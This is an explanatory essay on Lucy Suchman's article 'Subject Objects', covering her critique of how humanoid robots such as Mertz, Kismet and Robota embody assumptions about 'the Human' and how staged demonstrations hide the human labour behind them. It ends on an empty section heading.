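# Lucy Suchman's "Subject Objects" and the critique of humanoid companion robots

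## The article and the ideas behind it

"Subject Objects" is an article by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman about humanoid robots, which are robots with bodies or behaviour modelled on human beings. It appeared in the journal *Feminist Theory* in August 2011 (volume 12, number 2, pages 119–145). Anyone who builds a humanlike machine has to decide which human features to copy, and that decision depends on some idea of what a human being is. Suchman examines that idea. She calls the person it describes "the Human", who is supposedly universal but, on her reading, comes from a particular culture.

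Suchman compares the laboratory robot with the animals that biologists use as models, and calls it a "model (in)organism" because the likeness is only partial. She then examines three staged encounters between people and the robots Mertz, Kismet and Robota. The title is her name for such robots, which sit on the boundary between a subject, which acts, and an object, which is acted on. In her account, they both threaten and reaffirm that boundary. A machine that seems alive astonishes only people who expect machines to be lifeless. The three encounters lead her to understand the robot in different ways, depending on how people, setting and camera combine around it. Each encounter also implies a claim about what humanness is, and is staged so that its audience witnesses the robot in a particular way.

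### From the photocopier to the robot

Suchman studied an office photocopier before she turned to humanoid robots. She arrived at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 as a doctoral student in anthropology. As she recounts in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the enlarged 2007 edition of her first book, a group of Xerox customer service managers had come to PARC because customers found a new, feature-rich photocopier "too complicated", although Xerox had advertised that they need only press a green button. She persuaded her colleagues to install one at PARC and videotaped co-workers as they tried to use it. These scientists and engineers struggled too, so a lack of technical sophistication could not be the explanation. She concluded that any unfamiliar artefact takes work to interpret, and that better instructions would never remove that need.

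Her colleagues were designing a computerised "expert" adviser for the copier. It displayed opening questions, inferred a goal from the user's answers, and assigned that goal a plan, which was a fixed sequence of steps. When the user pressed a button or moved paper, the system located the action in the plan and displayed the next instruction. Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs so that they would explain themselves to each other. She arranged her transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it then showed them, and the designers' reasons for showing it.

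Most of what Suchman relied on to follow the users, above all their talk, fell in the first column. The copier registered only the few actions that changed its state. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) compares this to looking "through a pin-hole". People who misunderstand each other usually notice and repair the trouble, but the copier had very little information for detecting it.

In the first version of the book, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman generalized from this case. She argued that even when everything goes to plan, carrying the plan out takes abilities that it does not specify, because no plan can describe every circumstance in which someone will follow it. Readers often took her to be making the weaker claim that plans sometimes fail and people then improvise.

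Suchman spent 22 years at PARC before moving to Lancaster University in the United Kingdom, where she became professor of the anthropology of science and technology. Her interest had begun to shift before the 2007 edition. In *Human/Machine Reconsidered* (1998), she returned to whether machines have agency, which in its simplest sense means a capacity for action. She proposed reconsidering how anyone draws the boundary between people and machines, more than moving it. She carried this through in the 2007 edition. Instead of asking whether humans and machines are the same or different, she asked when the categories "human" and "machine" become relevant, how people make the two alike or different on a given occasion, and what follows. Several new chapters dealt with humanlike machines, and the 2011 article continues from there.

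### Robots with bodies

The copier's adviser followed the approach to planning then prevalent in artificial intelligence, which treats intelligence as reasoning over symbols. A robot built this way forms an internal description of its surroundings, computes a sequence of steps and executes them. Its body matters little except as the means of carrying out those steps. *Practices for a Machine Culture* (1999), an essay on joining cultural theory to AI research, traces the shift from this "classical" AI towards alternatives that take an agent's embodiment into account.

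Rodney Brooks, at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was central to that movement in robotics. He worked from the bottom up, starting with a machine that senses and acts in a real environment and expecting more complex abilities to develop. His group built Cog, a head and torso the size of a man's, to learn about its surroundings by trial and error. The researchers did not set out to imitate human development, but they found that the learning problems became easier when Cog took them in stages, much as a baby does.

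That finding prepared the way for Kismet, a robotic head that Cynthia Breazeal designed and programmed during her doctorate, in collaboration with Brooks, Brian Scassellati and others. A review of Breazeal's book *Designing Sociable Robots* in American Scientist (2003) describes her aim as a machine that can engage a person in many of the ways another human being can. Designers intend such "sociable robots" to interact with people through social cues such as gaze, facial expression and speech. Breazeal and her collaborators used the infant as a template for the engineering and treated the person facing the robot as part of the design.

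Suchman did not think the new robotics had gone far enough, though she might have welcomed it for taking up her own argument that action depends on its setting. In 2007 she wrote that the turn to situated computing had left the basic problems in place. *Figuring the Human in AI and Robotics*, a chapter of her 2007 book, argues that projects to build humanlike machines reveal their builders' assumptions about people, and that these assumptions are remarkably familiar for work presented as the leading edge. She had objected from the beginning that it was circular for engineers to write a theory of human reasoning into a machine and then put the machine forward as a model of the human. Giving the machine a body and a face does not remove the circularity if their design comes from an equally unexamined theory.

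### Figuration and enactment

To uncover such assumptions, Suchman borrows the idea of figuration from Donna Haraway, a feminist historian of science. Haraway starts from the premise that all language, including technical and mathematical language, is made up of figures, turns of phrase that carry associations from one area of life into another. She extends the idea from words to things, so a technology can be a figuration in material form. In *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, Suchman (2016) explains this as an arrangement that creates meaningful associations between persons and things. Before "Subject Objects", Suchman had applied the idea to software agents in *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, asking how people figure service both in words and in material form.

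A company that presents a household robot as a servant also assumes a household with someone to be served. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman takes up Alexandra Chasin's argument that the machine-as-servant renews the difference between "us" and those who serve us, while blurring the difference between human servants and appliances. Chasin observed that electronic appliances and domestic workers increased together in the United States during the Reagan and Bush years. The appliances did not replace the workers, but they helped make it seem natural that somebody, or something, should be there to serve.

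Figures have effects only when people keep putting them into practice. Suchman uses a second term, enactment, for producing a category or boundary through repeated practice. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that sexed and gendered bodies take shape over time as people repeat norms. Suchman suggests that technologies take shape similarly, as people repeat familiar forms.

A more ordinary example comes from Charles Goodwin's study of archaeologists in the field. To record the colour of soil, they wet a trowelful of dirt and hold it behind holes cut in a standard colour chart. Real dirt never quite matches the chart, so the reading takes trained judgement. This routine produces both a classified soil sample that archaeology can use and a competent archaeologist who can produce one. The dirt existed beforehand, but not as archaeological data. "Subject Objects" uses "enacted"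 in this sense when it describes a Human "enacted" in the design of robots. Besides expressing an opinion about people, roboticists build it into machines, demonstrate it and invite others to respond to it.

### Barad's cuts, and a patient under anaesthesia

The most demanding of Suchman's sources is Karen Barad, a theoretical physicist turned feminist philosopher. Barad writes, "Individuals do not preexist their interactions," reversing the common-sense view that people and things exist first and interact afterwards. She develops this idea from the physicist Niels Bohr. On her reading, the object studied in an experiment and the means of observing it form a single whole, which she calls the phenomenon. A particular apparatus makes a "cut" within the phenomenon between observer and observed, and a different apparatus would make the cut elsewhere. Subject and object are therefore results of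 the cut, and agency occurs in the whole arrangement rather than being an attribute of either side.

Computer work gives a mild example of how the cut between subject and object can move. Suchman cites Susanne Bødker's observation that a program is the object of the user's attention while it is unfamiliar or giving trouble. Once the work goes smoothly, the user works through the program, on a text or with a colleague, and the program is then on the user's side of the cut.

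Suchman's clearest example of a capacity that lies in an arrangement comes from Dawn Goodwin's study of how patients pass through anaesthesia. Before the operation, the patient keeps herself alive without help. As the drugs take effect, the staff transfer her vital functions, step by step, to an assembly of practitioners, machines and routines. She is now wholly dependent, but her body still gives many signs, sometimes ambiguous, that the anaesthetist has to read and respond to. Afterwards, the staff reverse the transfer until she can sustain herself again.

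Halfway through the operation, it is hard to say who or what is keeping the patient alive. The equipment needs someone to set and watch it, the anaesthetist needs the equipment, and both depend on what the patient's body reveals, so the capacity to keep her alive belongs to the combination. The boundary of "the patient" as a self-sustaining individual has also shifted, and the staff have to re-establish it before she leaves their care. *Demystifications and Reenchantments of the Humanlike Machine*, another chapter of the 2007 book, makes the general point that capacities for action are possibilities generated by particular arrangements of people and materials, whereas older accounts had treated them as inborn properties of an individual.

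The operating theatre example supports a modest claim, that what someone or something can do depends on the arrangement it is part of. Barad makes the much stronger claim that relations produce separate things in the first place. No description of an operating theatre could establish that, since it is a philosophical thesis that rests on a contested reading of quantum physics. A reader can doubt it and still accept most of Suchman's analysis of robots, because her descriptions of people and machines depend mainly on the modest claim.

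### What the relational view does and does not claim

Suchman declines to settle from first principles whether artefacts act, a question that Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, describes as pivotal for technology studies and still unresolved. She defines her subject as how the effect of machines-as-agents comes about, and why one might want to resist it. Readers could easily slide from the idea that agency arises in relations to the claim that robots are agents, and so a kind of person. Actor-network theory, a school in the social study of technology, somewhat encourages this inference by asking researchers to treat human and nonhuman contributions to social order symmetrically.

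The relational view counts against seeing the robot as a person. If the patient's capacities depend on an arrangement, so do the robot's, and a machine appears to act alone only when its programmers, maintainers and cooperative visitors are overlooked. A machine can also take part in agency without having a face. Suchman describes a civil engineer at a computer-aided design workstation, whose software does not simulate emotion or sociability. Together with site visits, meetings and documents, the software greatly extends what the engineer can do.

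The main objection to the idea that humans and machines constitute each other is that it seems to erase the real differences between them. A ventilator and a patient may share the work of breathing, but only the patient can die from a mistake, and that difference exists without anyone in the operating theatre having to enact it.

Suchman accepts part of the worry. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she writes that the idea that humans and artefacts are "mutually constituted" was a useful corrective but now needs a closer look, because the parties to an arrangement are not equal or interchangeable. She replies that differences are made in practice but still have consequences. In keyhole surgery, for example, the surgeon works from a camera image. The nurses' work of keeping the whole arrangement aligned becomes more central to the operation, but the nurses are at the margins of the picture.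 Someone chose how to frame that picture, and the choice affects whose skill gets recognised. Following Barad, Suchman holds that people need boundaries because meaning depends on them, and that those who draw them must answer for the results.

This answers the charge that Suchman ignores differences, but it explains less fully where the most persistent ones come from. Barad allows that materials "kick back" against what people do with them, so the world is not an arbitrary construction. This resistance can presumably include the patient's mortality. But the relational vocabulary is better for explaining how boundaries move than why some hardly move at all.

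Ten years after the article, Suchman still wrote of "enduring differences that matter between persons and machines", and cited the slow progress towards machines capable of social interaction as evidence. Chatbots that hold long, fluent conversations have since made much of that evidence out of date. The test she devised for the photocopier has held up better because it does not depend on a forecast. It involves recording what the people in an encounter do, how much of that reaches the machine, and who supplies the rest.

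## The robot as a model of the human

Xerox never offered its photocopier as a likeness of the people who used it. Roboticists do offer humanoid robots as likenesses of people. Suchman develops her argument against this across several writings. Reconstructed in order, it has four steps:

1. Anyone who builds a humanlike machine has to choose which capacities count as human.
2. Builders make that choice from the traditions and experience they happen to have.
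3. They present the finished robot as a likeness of human beings in general.
4. When the robot appears to work, its success seems to confirm the picture of the human that they built it from.

Builders of humanoid robots have to choose which human features to copy. Giving a robot eyebrows but no stomach, for example, reflects a judgement that eyebrows matter more in social interaction. These choices have varied widely. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", the robots are workers without feelings. The play dismayed the Japanese biologist Makoto Nishimura, who responded in the 1920s by building Gakutensoku, a humanoid that he hoped would embody the best of humanity.

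Suchman's charge of circularity depends on the last step. Suppose a team believes that human sociability consists largely of eye contact, taking turns and a few facial expressions. The team builds a robot with these features, and visitors chat to it happily. This shows that the features are enough to make visitors respond, but not that the visitors' own sociability consists of them, because people might respond just as warmly to something cruder. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio P(success | belief true) / P(success | belief false). If people respond to almost anything with eyes, that ratio is close to 1 and the robot's success is very weak evidence about human beings.

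### Students, encyclopedias and servants

Alison Adam, a historian of science who had spent two decades in computing, gives the best-documented account of whose picture of the human is built into machines, though it concerns programs without bodies. Suchman (2019), in *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen*, the German translation of a 2008 handbook chapter, retells Adam's study of Soar. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, started the Soar project to implement the theory of problem solving that he and Herbert Simon had published in 1972.

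Newell and Simon presented their theory as a general psychology of information processing. Adam examined who their experimental subjects were, a question Newell and Simon had treated as irrelevant. The subjects appear to have been all male and mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University, and they worked on formal logic, chess and cryptograms. Cognitive scientists nevertheless took the results to show that all intelligent behaviour is problem solving, a goal-directed search through a space of possibilities. Adam replied that those who claim a theory holds for everyone have to show that the details of the sample do not matter.

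Her finding does not refute the theory, since students in Pittsburgh may well use the same mental steps as anyone else when they play chess. The choice of tasks is the more serious problem. Even if everyone solves logic puzzles the same way, an experiment on puzzles cannot show that calming a frightened child is also a search through a space of possibilities.

Adam's other case is Cyc, a ten-year project led by Douglas Lenat and funded by American industry. Lenat thought that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, and he set out to supply it as a vast database of propositions. His team had to decide what kinds of objects exist in the world. They tacitly used dictionaries and encyclopedias as a guide to what everybody knows and kept adding objects as the need arose, and the expected completion date slipped well past the original ten years. Suchman concludes that practitioners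 in both projects treated the fields they happened to know as an adequate basis for modelling "the human".

Alexandra Chasin's work on machine servants extends the point from reasoning to manners. According to Suchman, Chasin holds that no universal, unmarked human identity exists, so a machine that performs humanness will also display marks of class, gender and nationality. A talking robot, for instance, has to speak some language in some accent. In *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, Suchman traces the software agent back to Jeeves, Bertie Wooster's valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories. She describes the dream that "every one of us can be a Bertie Wooster", in which "us" does not include Jeeves.

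This complicates the familiar idea that engineers build machines in their own image. Adam's evidence suggests that they modelled the machine's reasoning on people like themselves, while Chasin's suggests that they modelled its manners on the people who serve them. The Human of Suchman's article is therefore easier to recognise in the person the robot serves than in the robot's behaviour.

### A body, a face and a caregiver

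Roboticists can object that they stopped modeling humans as puzzle-solvers long ago. Sociable robots have bodies, display emotions and depend on people's company, all of which critics found missing from Soar. Some feminist critics agreed. Adam thought Rodney Brooks clearly recognized in his robotics that having a body affects what one can know, and Sarah Kember, who writes on feminism and artificial life, saw his work as a radical alternative to treating life as software.

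Suchman replies that the new robotics still puts the mind first. In her reading, it values the body because thinking works better with one, and then adds emotion and sociability as parts of a well-functioning rationality. She also doubts that the robots can cope with ordinary surroundings, since their designers seem to need a specially prepared "world" in which they have anticipated the relevant stimuli and allowed only suitable responses. Adam herself conceded that Brooks's robots model an individual with a body in physical surroundings more than a person in a society.

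The reply is only partly convincing. Moving from chess to eye contact changes which capacities count as human, so the claim that engineers' assumptions are old ones needs new evidence for the sociable robots. Weber (2005) provides some in *Helpless machines and true loving care givers*. She observes that roboticists often model the exchange between person and robot on the earliest exchanges between a caregiver and an infant, as Breazeal did with Kismet. She then asks how feminist critiques of technology apply to a field built on sociality and emotion, two concepts that also matter in those critiques.

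This design casts the machine as helpless and the visitor as the adult who soothes, encourages and makes allowances for it. Women have historically done most of that work, and Adam argues that accounts of science and knowledge routinely leave it out. A robot that depends on such care can look more capable than it is, because the visitor's skill at caring for the helpless makes up for what the robot can't do.

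A project description from Cynthia Breazeal's directory at MIT supports Weber's reading. It presents the pairing of one infant with one "culturally competent" caregiver as the experience to which "all infants are naturally exposed". Such pairs are common, but in many societies grandparents, older children and neighbours share the care of a baby from the start.

The same description also helps the roboticists. It proposes that the robot acquire social competence "in rough analogy to what is understood about how children develop", which is how scientists word a working hypothesis. All models simplify, and a roboticist can build on a theory of infancy without believing that it is complete or fits every child. If roboticists treat their models as working hypotheses, Suchman's third step overstates what they claim.

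A model is provisional if people revise it when it fails. If visitors do not respond to the robot as the theory of infancy predicts, an engineer can adjust the robot's eyebrows until they do, and nobody has to revise the theory. Phoebe Sengers, whom Suchman cites, makes a related complaint that AI researchers came to mention routinely that thinking depends on its situation, but most did not ask what this meant for their own relation to the things they studied.

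Suchman's argument needs a test too. Every idea has a history, and its origin does not settle whether it is true. If any capacity roboticists choose counts as historically particular, her second step can never fail, and we learn little from it. The step is informative only if the builders' background led them to leave out something that other people would have included.

Two kinds of finding would count against Suchman's argument. A laboratory might change its account of people because its robot failed, and then test the new account on people. Or builders with very different backgrounds might independently settle on the same capacities, which would suggest that their choices reflect something general about human beings. Gakutensoku supports her argument, but it is a single case, and its maker was responding to a European play.

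### Mice, an orangutan and Mertz

Suchman's phrase "model (in)organism" alludes to the mice, flies and worms that biologists breed for research. A biologist studies a mouse partly to learn about people, on whom the same experiment would be impossible or wrong. Roboticists likewise use humanoid robots to test theories of human cognition. People breed the animals and engineer the robots for the laboratory, and neither last long without people to maintain them. Both also carry over material from their predecessors, since a mouse inherits its genome and a robot may reuse motors, cameras and code from earlier machines.

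Suchman is at least as interested in how the robot differs from the laboratory animal as in how the two are alike. Biologists make their animals "progressively more standardised and replicable", so that one mouse can replace another and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. The humanoid robot is instead "individuated and naturalised". It gets a name, a character and a life story, and comes to seem like a creature with its own nature.

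This difference affects how well the robot serves as evidence. Laboratory mice are useful to science largely because they are standardised. A one-off robot with a personality may be more persuasive to a visitor, but another laboratory cannot order one to check the result. The contrast has weakened since many laboratories began to buy identical commercial humanoids, such as the small robot Nao, but it holds well for the one-off research robots that Suchman wrote about.

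MIT CSAIL's *Alumni Spotlight* on Lijin Aryananda, who built one of those robots, Mertz, illustrates how a machine acquires a life story. The example is not Suchman's. Aryananda had finished her doctorate and left for a research post in Zurich. The notice listed those she left behind: friends, colleagues, mentors "and one special friend she built with her own hands". It described Mertz as her "constant companion" for two years.

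The notice is an affectionate joke, not evidence that anyone at MIT was confused about what Mertz was, but nobody writes about a strain of mice this way. It also illustrates Suchman's remark that a robot's life is infused with the "ongoing – or truncated – labours of its affiliated humans". A strain of mice can outlast any researcher because breeders keep it going, whereas a one-off robot depends on the few people who know how it works. One of the people who knew how Mertz worked had just moved to Switzerland.

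In *Robot Visions*, Castaneda and Suchman (2014) extend the idea of the model (in)organism to a robot that does not look human, Lucy the Robot Orangutan. The roboticist Steve Grand built Lucy in an attempt to create an artificial life form with a mind of its own. In their reading, Grand treats the robot ape as a model of animal cognition and aspires to model human cognition too. They connect this with *Primate Visions*, Donna Haraway's history of primatology, in which children, AI programs and apes all appear as "almost minds".

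The comparison with primatology shows that a robot can depend on the figure of the Human without having a human face. When a child, an ape and a machine are all seen as "almost human", their many differences count only if they place each one nearer to an adult human mind or farther from it. Castaneda and Suchman end by asking how people might imagine robots other than as stand-ins for becoming human.

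They also call Lucy *their* model (in)organism, with some irony, because they study this one robot to learn about robotics more widely. But Kember had used Grand, Lucy's builder, as her main example of a promising alternative, so his work has supported opposite conclusions. Anyone who generalises from Lucy to robotics therefore takes on the burden of proof that Adam placed on Newell and Simon.

Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, philosophers of science who have written extensively on model organisms, doubt that non-living things can qualify. There is good reason for this doubt. Because mice and people share ancestors, a biologist who finds a mechanism in one has some reason to expect it in the other. A robot has no such connection to people, and someone had to design whatever likeness it has.

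Suchman can accept this, and already partly does so by writing "(in)organism" with brackets. The doubt even helps her, since a likeness that builders put into a machine is better evidence about the builders than about humanity. But it also means that the comparison with mice proves nothing by itself, though it is useful for drawing attention to the robot's name, its uniqueness and its keepers.

### The people who hold the robot up

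Suchman claims that the keepers' work tends to disappear from view. Chasin makes the same claim about the "labor-saving device", whose unseen workers include the people who make its chips, often in poor countries. Suchman adds Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that household appliances both depend on human work and create more of it.

Xu and Hauser (2024), in *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, provide an independent check through their study of a university engineering laboratory. Over about a year, they made 45 visits of two to five hours each and interviewed seven members of two projects. One project was building a humanoid that they call Dra, and the other was building BBot, a chair-shaped robot to carry hospital patients.

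The robot they describe was often "a helpless, even pathetic, figure". Dra hung from the ceiling in a harness. When the team tested new code for picking up a hammer-like object, one roboticist braced Dra's heels with his feet while another held its body. Coloured tape on the floor and table marked the only positions from which it could reach. During another test, team members kept touching Dra to feel whether it was overheating. One of them recalled trying for about two hours to remove a stripped screw and failing.

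The team's video of Dra cooking instant noodles shows little of this. Dra is alone in the frame for most of it, handling the pot, the noodles and the seasoning in numbered steps. It then hands the pot to a roboticist, and the caption reads "Good humanoid!" Off camera, an operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling Dra's movements. The roboticists had opened the packet, replaced the fiddly foil sachet with a plastic bottle, and poured the water themselves in case Dra spilled it on its own electronics. They also kept the cables and the tether out of shot.

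The study strongly supports Suchman on the amount of human labour involved and its absence from the picture. It fits her account of the roboticists' attitude less well. They knew exactly how much help Dra needed, taught each other how to give it, and cheered when Dra finally got the lid off a bottle. They also labelled the video a teleoperation demo and showed on screen how much they had sped it up. People who saw only the robot in the frame could not see the labour, but even they could learn much of the truth from the video's title.

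Xu and Hauser accept that the demonstrations were theatrical, but they interpret the roboticists' absence from the frame mainly as "stepping back" so that the robot could display its emerging autonomy. This describes the team's feelings well but fits the noodle video less well, because the operator never stepped back from the controls. Their word "care" also needs some caution. The team did physically handle the robot, whether or not that counts as care. But although Xu and Hauser say that the care surprised them, they then sorted their observations with categories from nursing research, which would tend to bring out more of it.

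The roboticists understood other people's work less well than their own. Members of the BBot team told one another that their robot would free nurses from wheeling patients around the hospital. The project had no nurses, so the engineers relied on their own idea of what nurses do while moving patients and how much of that a motorised chair could take over.

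## Three robots and how they were shown

Most people who have an opinion about a research robot have seen it only on film. Suchman calls the combination of the film's setting, camera position, choice of people and, often, commentary a staging. Each staging puts viewers in a particular position to see what happens and vouch for it, which she calls witnessing.

Experimenters have depended on witnesses since at least the seventeenth century. Robert Boyle had respectable gentlemen watch his air-pump. He also described his experiments in such detail that readers who had never seen the pump could feel they had been in the room. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer called this "virtual witnessing". An online film of a robot offers much the same experience, but viewers see only what the camera recorded and cannot try the robot themselves. They can vouch that the robot behaved in a certain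 way once, although the film may lead them to conclude that it always does.

### Mertz in the lobby

Aryananda built Mertz, an expressive robot head, to find out whether a robot could get to know people by meeting them. *A Few Days of A Robot's Life in the Human's World* (Aryananda, 2007) starts from the goal of putting robots in homes, where they would have to tell household members apart. Face recognition systems of the time usually needed someone to introduce each person and label the pictures. Aryananda's software instead detected and followed faces, saved the images, and grouped those that seemed to show the same person.

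She tested Mertz in a public lobby, on passers-by who knew nothing about it, partly because research prototypes often fail outside the laboratory. In the final experiment, Mertz encountered a few hundred people over eight days and collected more than 100,000 face images.

Aryananda's *Out in the World* had reported on an earlier trial in 2005. Mertz ran for seven hours a day over five days on the ground floor of MIT's Stata Center. It had two cameras and a desk microphone. To encourage people to talk, it repeated fragments of the speech sounds it picked up. Aryananda wanted to know whether passers-by would stay long enough to be photographed and speak in short, repeated words that a robot could learn. The software detected 114,880 faces, about 82% of them correctly, from at least 600 people. She also transcribed 3,027 recordings from at least 200 speakers. About 37% of the recordings were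 intelligible speech addressed to the robot.

Suchman looks at a different record of Mertz's time in the lobby, a short phone video that a group of passers-by made and posted on YouTube. In a 2013 talk, Suchman (2016) explains that she loves this clip because it was impromptu, whereas most demonstrations are carefully set up to show off certain aspects of a robot. She follows the encounter moment by moment. The visitors do everything they can to be successful partners for the robot, turning themselves into "appropriately cartoonish subjects" that it can deal with. Then they turn to each other, asking questions and laughing, and Mertz becomes an object of their shared puzzlement and pleasure.

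Suchman also describes the encounter from the robot's side. Mertz converts bits of sound and movement into signals and produces more or less sensible replies. Its sensors register the visitors as "noisy objects". So the robot and the visitors switch between being subject and object during the clip, and the people are sometimes more robotic than Mertz.

Much of this fell outside an experiment on face recognition and word learning. Suchman mentions moments when people physically imitate the robot, and feelings that pass between those present. She calls these the experiment's "immeasurable results", a phrase borrowed from Donna Haraway. The researchers' categories were not designed to capture them, and she says they appear in none of the graphs or papers.

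That is slightly too strong, because one of Aryananda's graphs compares the pitch of people's voices. Both men and women spoke to Mertz in a higher voice than they used with other people, and women's pitch seemed to vary more. This fits Suchman's description of visitors adjusting themselves to the robot. The evidence that they simplified their sentences is weaker. One-word utterances made up 38.6% of the speech addressed to Mertz and 38% of all intelligible speech. The second figure includes speech addressed to Mertz, so the comparison understates any difference, but there is little sign of a dramatic change.

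In Aryananda's lists of common words, the three most frequent on each of the five days were "hello", "you" and "it" (counted together with "it's"). People say "you" when they treat a robot as a partner and "it" when they discuss the robot with a friend. The lists are what one would expect if many visitors switched between these two attitudes, but they cannot confirm Suchman's reading because they do not record what each "it" referred to.

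### Kismet on film

Kismet's software used cameras to detect skin tones, bright colours and movement, and a microphone to pick up the visitor's voice. It classified the tone of voice, for example as praising or scolding, without interpreting the words. Cynthia Breazeal also gave the robot internal variables, which she called drives, that changed with the amount of company and stimulation it received. The drives helped determine its facial expression. It answered people in babble.

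Some of the social cues solved engineering problems. When a visitor leaned in too close for the cameras, Kismet drew back, and the visitor would usually move away, as if from a person who wanted more space, which gave the robot a better view of the visitor's face.

In her 2008 handbook chapter, Suchman examines the films of Kismet that MIT put on its website. They show a series of "interactions" between the robot, Breazeal and a few other selected people, with framing and narration that guide what viewers see. Suchman places the films somewhere between a documentary and a "demo", the engineer's term for running a system in front of an audience to show that it works. Unlike a documentary, which records what happened on one occasion, a demo implies that it would happen again.

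A film of a successful demo shows the same result every time someone plays it. Suchman argues that this suggests the robot's abilities are lasting and reliable, and even that they go on developing, as a living creature's would. She compares the effect to the "ethnographic present", the anthropologist's habit of describing people visited years ago in the present tense, as if they could not have changed. Kismet is now a museum exhibit, but in the films it still turns its head towards Breazeal. Photographs of Cog, the larger MIT robot, showed it from the waist up, so that it seemed to stand freely, although it could not move around.

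The visitors to Mertz chose what to say to the robot and kept their own recording. Someone who watches the Kismet films is in a weaker position, because they see partners the laboratory selected, one of whom designed the robot, and cannot know how other encounters went.

Researchers have ordinary reasons for making films this way. A film of Kismet failing to find a face would explain little about how it works. Breazeal also published tests with people who had not met the robot before, so the films were never the only evidence. Suchman's criticism matters most when journalists or the public take a film as a record of typical performance. She makes a good case that the films are easy to misread in this way, but she infers this from the films themselves. Finding out how many people misread them would take a study of their audiences.

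### Robota in a school

Robota was a humanoid doll, 45 centimetres high, with motorised arms, legs and head. The Aurora project used it to study whether robots could be useful toys in the therapy and education of children with autism. *Robot-mediated joint attention in children with autism* (Robins, Dickerson and colleagues, 2004) drew on a study of four children aged five to ten at a primary school in Essex. Each child had about nine sessions over twelve weeks, averaging three minutes each.

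The team set the robot up as a "dancing toy" that moved through a fixed routine to recorded nursery rhymes. It stood on a table in a room the children knew and was connected to a laptop that the experimenter operated. Two unattended cameras filmed the sessions, because the team thought adding camera operators would mean too many strangers for the children. The experimenter did not start conversations but replied when a child approached him.

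The researchers studied joint attention, which means sharing interest in something with another person, for example by pointing at it and checking that the other person is looking. Children with autism often find this difficult. The team chose one session from each of three children and analysed extracts, timing glances and movements to a tenth of a second.

In one extract, Robota's left leg had stuck, and a five-year-old boy who used only two or three words was sitting on the experimenter's lap in front of the robot. He leaned towards the leg, touched the foot, pushed it, and put his face almost against it. The experimenter then looked at the leg too. The boy stood up, turned round and made a sound, then made another when he and the experimenter were looking at each other. He looked down and flicted out his own right leg, the mirror image of the robot's left, and kept looking at it until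 the experimenter looked too.

His teacher had assessed him six months earlier as a child who played alone and showed little interest in what others were doing. Robins and colleagues argue that he was skilfully directing an adult's attention, and that the robot helped by giving the two of them something to look at together. In his doctoral thesis, Robins reports that the robot also played this role between children, and he calls it a "social mediator".

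Their interpretation is plausible, but less secure than the precise timings suggest. The transcript records the boy flicking the same leg earlier, before he turned to the experimenter, so the movement could have been play or simple imitation. The argument depends on the order of the glances around the second flick. The researchers also selected extracts that illustrated joint attention well from 115 minutes of film, so the extracts can show that these children were capable of it, but not how often they did it or whether the robot worked better than another interesting toy.

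The abstract of "Subject Objects" attributes a different kind of witnessing to each of the three robots but does not describe the kinds. The roboticists' report on the Essex trials suggests where the difference may lie. Visitors and viewers judged what Mertz and Kismet could do. Robota repeated a fixed routine, and for a while failed to do so, but it did not need to impress anyone. The researchers were watching the child, and they ask their readers to vouch for his social abilities.

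With Mertz, Suchman contrasted the researchers' graphs with her own close reading. The report also changes that contrast, because the Aurora team did a close reading themselves. They used conversation analysis, which studies how people fit their talk and gestures to one another's and is closely related to ethnomethodology, the sociological tradition that shaped Suchman's early work. They still did not evaluate the children's smiling, laughing or giggling, which they saw in every child during the trials but mention only as an "anecdotal remark". Haraway's phrase about immeasurable results applies here too, although the team could presumably have counted smiles.

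Ian Roderick objects to the purpose of such trials. His *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling* (2023) examines three comparisons that researchers use for therapy robots: a crutch, a bridge and a simplified human. Comparing the robot to a crutch suggests that the child lacks social ability and will acquire it by practising with the robot. But a crutch supports people while they walk, whereas the robot usually stays in the therapy room, and researchers can only hope that the skills will carry over. Comparing it to a bridge suggests that the child lives in a world of objects and has to cross into a human one, while nobody expects the therapist to cross the other way.

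The comparison with a simplified human is the most relevant to Suchman's argument. Designers give a therapy robot few expressions because they think a child with autism will find it easier to deal with. Roderick argues that the robot then also becomes a picture of the child as a simplified, incomplete person. He adapts a term from the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson and calls this "mimetic disabling", meaning that a device intended to help the child reinforces the idea that the child is less than fully human. On his account, roboticists' idea of the Human is therefore also a standard that some people fail to meet.

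The Essex study partly escapes this criticism. It looked for abilities that other methods might miss, and found a boy with almost no words managing an adult's attention. Roderick's evidence also consists of what researchers write about robots. It shows how they describe children with autism, but he does not test whether a robot changes how a therapist or parent treats a child. His point about the crutch is harder to answer, because the boy's success with a stuck leg does not show that he found it easier to share attention when Robota was not there.

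### What one video can show

Like the Essex transcripts, Suchman's reading of the Mertz clip preserves the order of events, which averages and word counts remove. That order matters because she claims that people attend to the robot, then to one another, and that what the robot is to them changes each time. One clear example is enough to show that this happens and that a conversation with a robot can depend heavily on the visitors' efforts. Xu and Hauser needed a year in a laboratory to document this kind of hidden work.

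Hundreds of people met Mertz and the clip shows only one group, so it cannot establish how common the pattern is. The film was impromptu, but the visitors still staged it themselves. They chose to film themselves and publish the result, and people are probably more likely to post an encounter that made them laugh. These visitors may also have exaggerated for the phone.

Aryananda's recordings would allow a better test. She had already separated speech addressed to the robot from other speech, so a researcher could count how often people switched between the two and check whether they switched after the robot failed to respond sensibly. If most visitors spoke only to Mertz, or only about it, Suchman's clip would be unusual.

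A count alone cannot support her stronger claim that the visitors are "robotically subjectified", meaning roughly that they become robot-like subjects as they adapt to the machine. An adult can use short words with a toddler without becoming like one, and the visitors may have been playing a part that they fully understood. Their laughter with each other suggests that they could stop whenever they liked. The clip supports the claim that they changed their behaviour for the robot, but it is much weaker evidence that the encounter changed what kind of subjects they were.

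### Demonstrations and abilities, then and now

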